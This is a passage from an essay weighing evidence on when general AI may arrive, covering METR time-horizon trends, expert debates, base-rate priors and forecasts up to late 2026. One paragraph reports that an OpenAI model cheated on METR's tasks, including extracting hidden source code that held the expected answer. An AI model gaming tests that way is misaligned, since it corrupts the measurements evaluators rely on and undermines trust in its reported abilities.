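LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. He thinks today's systems lack a model of the physical world that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan. Such a model should learn from video, which is much harder to predict than text. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* explains that this is because video has no units comparable to tokens and its pixels can be combined in unmanageably many ways. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits.

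LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one network turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers and a second network predicts the next list from the current one. Because JEPA predicts these lists instead of pixels, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the fluttering of leaves, and keep the path of an approaching car. Training must prevent the first network from giving every scene the same list, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. In October 2024 LeCun said getting all of this to work would take years, "if not a decade".

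Sutton won his Turing Award for reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. Supporters of scaling often cite it, but Benson-Tilsen points out that somebody still has to invent the general methods. Sutton himself regards language models as a dead end because they imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. His proposed design, OaK, is an agent that sets itself subproblems, learns a skill for each, learns what each skill leads to, and plans with that knowledge. It would keep learning while in use, which present networks do badly. In talks over many years, Sutton has given human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

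Chollet designed the ARC tests, including the one on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and thinks ordinary language models mainly reuse patterns stored in training. At Ndea, the company he co-founded in 2025, he wants to build a system that writes a small new program for each unfamiliar problem, with a neural network suggesting which possible programs to try first. In August 2025 he said he had lowered his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, after newer models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

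Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, draws on neuroscience. He theorises that the human cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, which each learn their own models of objects by combining what they sense with how the body moves, and then vote on what is there. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is building a system called Monty on these principles. In published experiments, Monty recognised simulated household objects after little training, but this is far from general intelligence.

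Four such people look for the missing part in four different places, which supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that nobody can show the ideas to be complete. However, their dates do not support his median of 2075. Chollet's five years end in 2030 and LeCun's decade in 2034, while Sutton's figures imply about 40% by the end of 2036. All three may be too hopeful about their own methods, and the estimates come from different years. But a person can believe that language models lack something essential and still expect AGI within the decade. A discovery at AMI Labs or Ndea also would not necessarily leave the present leaders behind. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI was using it within a year.

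### Demski's replies

Demski accepted much of the diagnosis. He had found that models explained textbook category theory flawlessly but made basic mistakes when applying it in a slightly new way. The Navier–Stokes proof and other mathematical discoveries of 2026 have made that example out of date. They don't show whether models pass Benson-Tilsen's test, which was to invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. Benson-Tilsen had already said that he expected impressive results on problems that can be solved by manipulating existing concepts. Demski also warned against defining "creative" as whatever machines cannot do yet.

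Demski first replied that the companies have changed their method before, in 2022 and again in 2024. A model that only predicts text can at best produce the kinds of text that people have written in quantity. Training on human feedback, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, raised that limit to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of September 2024 raised it again, to whatever an automatic check can test, which may lie far beyond human ability. Demski saw no reason for the changes to stop there.

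Benson-Tilsen answered that doubling the number of horses pulling a carriage from one to two to four to eight does not mean horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but through a series of new inventions, and the earlier doublings were little help in predicting when those would come. He thinks the rapid rise of language models came mainly from the store of human writing, which companies have now largely used. Demski compared progress to water rising behind a dam that might soon overflow, and Benson-Tilsen replied that the rising water came from another dam upstream whose gates were already fully open.

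The deadline matters here. By Demski's count, a major change of method comes about every two years. That left time for one or two human-made changes before AI began to speed up research, and he was unsure whether they would be enough. The same pace would bring five or six changes between the debate and the end of 2036. But Demski expects the growth of computing power to slow around 2030 for lack of money, and his yearly probability of general AI falls sharply after that.

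Another participant, Mateusz, objected that fixing one weakness after another resembles whack-a-mole, because new weaknesses keep appearing. He asked why this approach should work for AI ability when the same people call it hopeless for AI safety. Demski's second reply was that a company whose new training method fails can try another, whereas the makers of a superintelligent system may get no chance to correct a flaw they missed. Mateusz agreed that enough attempts would succeed eventually, but he answered that the disputed claim was about 2030 and that repairing many separate failures may never reach their common cause. His answer seems right to me as far as it goes, though a later deadline weakens it too.

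Demski's third reply was that an AI lacking some human abilities could still speed up the search for them. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments. Several generations of students might take thirty years to build a new kind of system that a professor has in mind, and Demski asked what would happen if that work took a few weeks. Even a model with no original ideas could combine good ideas from thousands of papers, while people supplied the new ones.

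Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the relevant research, but thought it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two. He argued that most researchers never have the kind of insight needed, and a lucky one has it once, after a long struggle, so freeing up their time would not produce many more. He also thought the companies were working on the wrong thing, so that even tripling their speed wouldn't help. Demski questioned the comparison with rare genius, since programmers often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through a series of small improvements, and AI researchers can quickly see whether a change works. Even a factor of two would matter, because it is the difference between the two columns of the table above, where the average chance rises from 20% to 40%.

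In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord sided more with Benson-Tilsen on this point. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, research also involves choosing experiments, noticing the important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, and AI had not yet demonstrated those abilities. Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

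By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability for 2030 from 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen still did not understand how he reached even 30%. The change is only weak evidence for the sceptical case, because Demski had said at the start that his estimates varied between years and decades depending on whom he had talked to last.

Cole Wyeth, a reader who studies the theory of ideal agents, moved the other way, toward shorter timelines. He had commented that the best argument against short timelines was that the models couldn't act competently over long periods. He said he would change his mind if they could handle realistic software tasks that take a person more than 8 to 16 hours. In 2026 he lost a bet on AI progress and wrote that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. His change of mind is more informative than Demski's because he had said in advance what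 would persuade him.

### Building without understanding

The missing ideas may matter less if people can build things they don't understand. Farmers bred faster horses and woollier sheep for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put this example to Benson-Tilsen, who replied that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined, while AI developers have no such stock of working minds. Benson-Tilsen would expect AGI substantially sooner if companies were altering and recombining detailed copies of human brains.

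The reply is strong only if human writing is a poor substitute for that stock. Demski thinks human writing, together with training on checkable problems, contains enough traces of how people think for a large network to learn the important habits. Benson-Tilsen thinks most of those habits never show up in writing. Both recognised that their wider disagreement depended on this point.

The aeroplane is a harder case for him, because nobody had a flying machine to breed from. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn they tested about two hundred small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and in December 1903 they flew. Ludwig Prandtl did not publish a mathematical theory of lift for real wings until 1918. The Wrights relied on quick measurements and many attempts, much as Demski expects AI companies to do.

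They did know, however, that they had to solve the problems of lift, power and control. Otto Lilienthal had also glided as far as 250 metres in the 1890s, so they had good evidence that wings could carry a person. Benson-Tilsen wants evidence of that kind for general intelligence before he will accept a forecast that it is only a few years away, and he does not think language models have provided it yet.

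## The view that present companies will probably build it within ten years

People who think the present companies will probably build general AI by 2036 believe the evidence Benson-Tilsen asks for already exists. AI systems have improved for more than a decade as companies gave them more computing power and data and better training, and they have passed one predicted limit after another. On this view, nobody needs to know which ideas are missing. If an ability has grown at a steady rate for years, the best guess is that it will keep growing, and anyone who expects it to stop should say where and why.

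Text prediction has the steadiest record. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that a short formula fitted the average penalty per token:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in training. Training can't remove the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as many weights cut the second term by about 54%, and ten times as many tokens cut the third by about 48%. Doing both takes about a hundred times the computing power and roughly halves the part of the penalty that training can remove. The improvement is regular but expensive, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities a lower penalty will bring.

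Models have kept gaining abilities, including some that critics had ruled out. LeCun argued in 2023 that small errors would ruin any long piece of work by a language model. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model can't correct its mistakes, it has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without an error. Error rates have since fallen, and agents now notice and repair many of their mistakes. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In mid-2025, the best models solved only a few of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the same set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

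### METR's time horizon

Most extrapolations use METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.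 Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. Each model attempts each task six times.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*b*). With an illustrative *b* of 0.86, that is a fifth of *h*, and a model that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks succeeds four times in five at two-hour tasks.

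| METR published | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update for which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

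AI time horizons used to grow more slowly. METR first estimated that they had doubled every seven months since 2019, and in January 2026 METR (2026) revised the long-run doubling time to 196 days. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or doubling times of about 7.6 and 3.6 months.

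Even people who follow the measure closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the forecast already looked much too conservative.

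### Extending the line

If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, after *m* months it is *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*). A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow 512-fold in three years if it doubled every four months, to about 20,500 hours, or ten years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow 35-fold, to about 1,400 hours, or a little over eight months of work. Only a model with the longer horizon could take on a large research programme alone.

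The choice of doubling time matters less over ten years. A forty-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is eleven doublings away. Doubling every four months would reach that in mid-2030, and doubling every seven months would reach it in the spring of 2033. It would take until after 2036 only if the doubling time rose above eleven months. Someone can therefore doubt every forecast for 2027 and still think general AI is likely by 2036.

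The trend could slow that much. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising quickly once it is large. The November update doesn't show a drop yet. Even at the 2019–2023 pace, AI could do career-length tasks by about the end of 2033, unless a shortage of chips or money slowed progress further.

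### Objections to the measure

Some objections imply that the horizon is too long by a constant factor. METR's testers have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and someone who knows the project less. In METR's first paper on the measure, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. An employee who fails half the time is also not much use, so 80% success may be a fairer standard, or 99%, though METR would need many more tasks to measure that.

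A constant factor delays the date without changing the growth rate. Dividing by 18 requires about four more doublings, and moving from 50% to 80% requires a little over two more. With both corrections, doubling every four months reaches a career's length in 2032, but doubling every seven months reaches it just after the end of 2036. The argument therefore holds with these corrections only if growth stays faster than its long-run average.

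The growth rate looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possibility that remains untested.

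Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in time horizons in those years required little improvement in ability, but this can't explain the rise from five hours to forty.

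The difficulty of a task also depends on more than its length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it never solved share some feature that more training doesn't help with, average performance could keep rising while models continue to fail those tasks. The evidence so far is that the number of unsolved tasks is shrinking. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

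These estimates are uncertain partly because so few of the tasks are long. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but their lengths are also partly estimates, so "about a working week" could easily be off by a factor of two.

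Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June, exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

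The most serious objection is that real work rarely comes with clear instructions and a way to check the result automatically. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but from different starting levels, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Its November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

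*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the chart implies horizons 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, which would delay the forecast by 20 months at the fast pace or three years at the slow one. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If this second finding holds, it would weaken the forecast more than the first.

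Four months is a short period, however, and staff tend to give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide part of the improvement. Some tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. These are reasons to wait for more data, but the existing data still counts as evidence. The extrapolation works only if the horizon for ordinary work grows about as fast as the horizon for tidy tasks, and there is little evidence of that so far.

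### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam estimated some of the horizons from another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI built it because each benchmark is useful only for a while. A test can't separate models that all score near zero or all score near 100%.

The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and it chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores under the rule

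expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link their tests. Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful, and no score on it corresponds to general AI.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its December 2025 analysis found that progress became nearly twice as fast during 2024. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the highest at the time, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored higher by November 2026.

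Two measures built in different ways both sped up in 2024, so the speed-up is less likely to be an accident of METR's tasks. They share a weakness, though, because benchmarks, like those tasks, consist mostly of questions with checkable answers. The index can also hide uneven abilities. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

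### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, has built a mathematical model from trends like these. Its latest forecast covers two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and so would meet most definitions of general AI.

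The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. It first estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to be able to take over a company's programming, by extending one of three trends: METR's horizon, AI companies' revenue, or the speed-up that AI gives programmers. As AI does more of the research, algorithms improve faster, which in turn makes AI better. The researchers run the model many times with different assumptions and count how many runs reach each milestone by a given date.

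A simplified calculation shows how the speed-up trend gives a date. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that full automation of programming corresponded to a speed-up of twenty. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so programming would be fully automated around May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

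In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming nobody deliberately slows progress, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed the forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. They kept only the simulated futures that matched it, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations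 gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Such a large change relies heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecast also changed in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the date for automated programming forward by over a year, partly because Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought it would require from three years to one. The precise dates mean little because this threshold is so uncertain.

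Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic criticism that METR's report is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but doesn't address whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field. That may depend on data that only those fields can supply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Neither objection does much to weaken the case for 2036, because the group's dates would still fall within the decade if they were wrong by five years.

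### Patel and other recent converts

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind after arguing for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job held them back. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

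Mathematics persuaded Patel, though he accepts that AI has mostly solved problems other people posed and has done little to invent new fields. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models better and don't much care whether it comes with a theory. Like Demski, he expects a system that only combines known ideas and tests the results to achieve a great deal. He cites the transformer, which a friend who works in AI thinks people could have invented two years earlier from published ideas.

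In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, but he now expects automated research to supply what is missing. His forecast therefore depends on whether faster routine research leads to the necessary ideas, a question Demski and Benson-Tilsen could not settle.

Others give similar or slightly lower figures. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will leave AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent, Ege Erdil, gives about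 20%.

### The company leaders' dates

The heads of the three leading companies all give dates well before 2036. In February 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel he was about 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch it would take one to three. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, speaking in Davos that January, gave a 50% chance that a system with all of people's cognitive abilities, a stricter standard than most, would exist by the end of the decade. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in Delhi in February that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

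All three leaders need investors, and their companies spend far more on computing than they could justify if AI stopped improving. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. So a leader who privately expected general AI in 2045 would have good reasons not to say so.

Company leaders have reason to predict general AI soon whether or not it is coming, so their forecasts give outsiders little information. Suppose an outsider gives general AI by 2030 a 30% chance, and thinks a company head would predict it 95% of the time if it were coming and 90% of the time if it were not. The prediction should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 31%. Learning that the company head owns shares in the company shouldn't lower it below 30%, because a financial interest doesn't make the forecast false. Outsiders can learn from what leaders see inside their companies only when the companies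 publish it or give access to an outside evaluator such as METR.

Some people who don't sell AI also support this view. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and wants an industry-wide pause, and Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take the view seriously. But many of these supporters read one another's work, and several changed their forecasts in the same two weeks because of the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

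## The view that the date is too uncertain to call

People who take this position think nobody knows enough about what general AI requires to be confident that it is near or far off. They can doubt both Benson-Tilsen's median of about 2075 and Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 without having a better date. They spread the probability over several decades, and the share that falls before the end of 2036 depends heavily on where they start.

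### Seventy years without success

A forecaster who knows little about a subject usually starts from a base rate, but general AI has never been built, so there are no past cases to count, only a record of failure. That record begins in 1956, when the field of AI started at a Dartmouth College workshop with general AI among its aims. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson used the record to estimate a probability. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that general AI did not yet exist. He then asked what chance that person should give general AI of being built by 2036.

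The method needs a guess at the chance of success in the first year, say 1 in 300. This is like having already watched 300 imaginary years, one of which brought success. Each real year of failure adds one to the total, so after the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because the numbers in between cancel. The chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

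Davidson based the starting value on broad comparisons, such as how often a serious scientific field succeeds in building an ambitious but feasible technology. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Starting at 1 in 300 amounts to thinking, in 1956, that general AI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Other starting values give other answers:

| Chance in the first year | Counting from | Chance of general AI in 2027–2036 |
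|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1956 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 2000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 1956 | 12.3% |

The last row uses the rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, which suits someone who knows nothing about the question. Davidson rejects it for AI because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. It also gives odd results when combined with other possibilities. For example, someone who started out 20% sure that general AI is impossible, and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule, would now be about 95% sure it is impossible.

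Counting years may be misleading, since far more people work on AI now than in 1965. Davidson also counted percentage increases in the total years of work by AI researchers and in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both have been growing unusually fast, so by these measures the next decade contains many more chances of success than an average decade since 1956. If it brought as much proportional growth in research effort as thirty average years, the starting estimate of 1 in 300 would give a probability of 30/399, or 7.5%. Davidson's own estimates for the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% for researchers' work and 15% for computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

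A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson uses the trials only to describe a spread of beliefs about how much effort general AI needs. A model in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his after a few decades. This answers the technical complaint, but the starting value is still a guess, and it affects the estimate more than the record of failure does. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so a very low estimate from this method mostly reflects pessimism about the prospects in 1956.

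### What the isolated forecaster would find

Davidson's forecaster works in isolation, so the method deliberately leaves out what today's machines can do. They can prove famous theorems and do a week's worth of programming, but they lose money running a shop. Davidson accepts that some people consider this kind of evidence the most important.

Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence from today's systems could change the estimate. A chance of 2.6% means odds of 10 to 369. Suppose today's systems are twenty times as likely to exist in 2026 if general AI will arrive by 2036 as they are if it won't. The odds then become 200 to 369, a chance of 35%. If the systems are only five times as likely, the chance is 12%, and reaching 50% takes a factor of about 37. The results from Davidson's favoured starting values differ by a factor of only six, so disagreement about the evidence can easily matter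 more than disagreement about the starting value.

The factor depends mainly on how often a world still decades away from general AI would contain systems like these. Benson-Tilsen would say quite often, because he thinks conversation takes less general intelligence than people had assumed, while those who expect general AI soon would say rarely. The base rate can't settle that disagreement, but a forecaster who starts near 3% and ends above 50% must think present systems are very strong evidence.

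### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord argues that because experts disagree, forecasts should span a wide range of dates. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he reasons that anyone who gives a narrow range must think it unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree see things more clearly. Those people currently include Kokotajlo and the expert panel, whose median is 2050. They come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

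Ord adds that experts associated with a single year often give a wide range of possible dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader of the *Broad Timelines* post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence was even wider, from 2027 to 2195.

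Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and would double the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A straight line between that estimate and his median gives a little over 40% by the end of 2036, many times the base rate. A wide range therefore doesn't imply a low chance in the next ten years, and general AI could arrive before AI that meets Ord's stricter standard.

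One weakness of relying on disagreement among experts is that they keep changing their estimates. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues moved their dates much earlier. Anyone who averages the experts' estimates would have to move towards earlier dates too, and would also have to decide how much weight to give each expert. Another commenter on the forum accepted Ord's wide distribution but put a 50% chance on AI research being fully automated within five years, and thought that deferring to other experts made little difference.

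Ord's technical reasons are stronger. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks steady progress on benchmarks gives little indication of how many remain, because after each supposedly final test there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to general AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede much of this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that it is unclear what horizon would let AI take over a company's programming, or whether any finite horizon would.

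If the trend holds, though, even a threshold a thousand times longer would be reached only three to six years later, after ten more doublings. To spread the date over decades, a forecaster must also think that growth will slow, or that doing well-defined tasks of any length would not amount to general intelligence. Ord takes both possibilities seriously. He says an AI that learned to run a café the way models learned mathematics would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

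Ord also doubts that very high intelligence would be enough for most senior jobs. A new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, able to learn any job but without the experience to run Apple. He estimates that this would add a delay of six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The delay would matter much more under the panel's definition, which sets a professional standard, than under one based on tests of mental ability.

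### Erdil's 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the more cautious side in the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, though he said 10% to 20% during the debate. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil doubts that better software alone could set off such an explosion. AI systems would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of data, with each improvement speeding up the next, until ten years of progress took perhaps six months. He doesn't rule this out, but thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence.

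Erdil no longer forecasts slow progress. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In March, Forethought still used him as an example of long timelines, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. If the explosion and full automation count as one milestone, a straight line from 10% or 20% at the end of 2028 to 50% in 2040 gives roughly 40% at the end of 2036. This estimate is rough because the two events differ, but it puts Erdil close to Ord and far above the base rate.

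### Wiblin's four unknowns

In the video *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) said the year's evidence had brought his expected date for general AI forward by about a year, and that fully automated AI research now looked plausible in 2028. He gave four reasons why he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Excellent programming is clearly not enough, but large numbers of fast AI researchers might make up for being mediocre at other parts of the job. Present models may also lack some crucial ability that current training can hardly teach, such as learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations or having original insights. It is also unclear how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on everything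 else. If it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a poor manager. Wiblin suspects the companies know more about this from their own experiments than they have published. Automating AI research might not speed it up much if researchers are mainly short of computing power for experiments. If a company replaced its whole staff with AI, progress might be only twice as fast, or it might be twenty times as fast.

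Some of these unknowns matter more than others for 2036. Slow self-improvement is a good reason to doubt a forecast for 2027 or 2028, but even if research only doubled in speed, the next decade could still bring up to twenty years of progress at the old pace. A missing ability, or skills that don't carry over from mathematics to management, could delay general AI well beyond 2036.

The same ignorance makes it hard to rule out an early date. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that people were "flying blind".

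### Splitting the question

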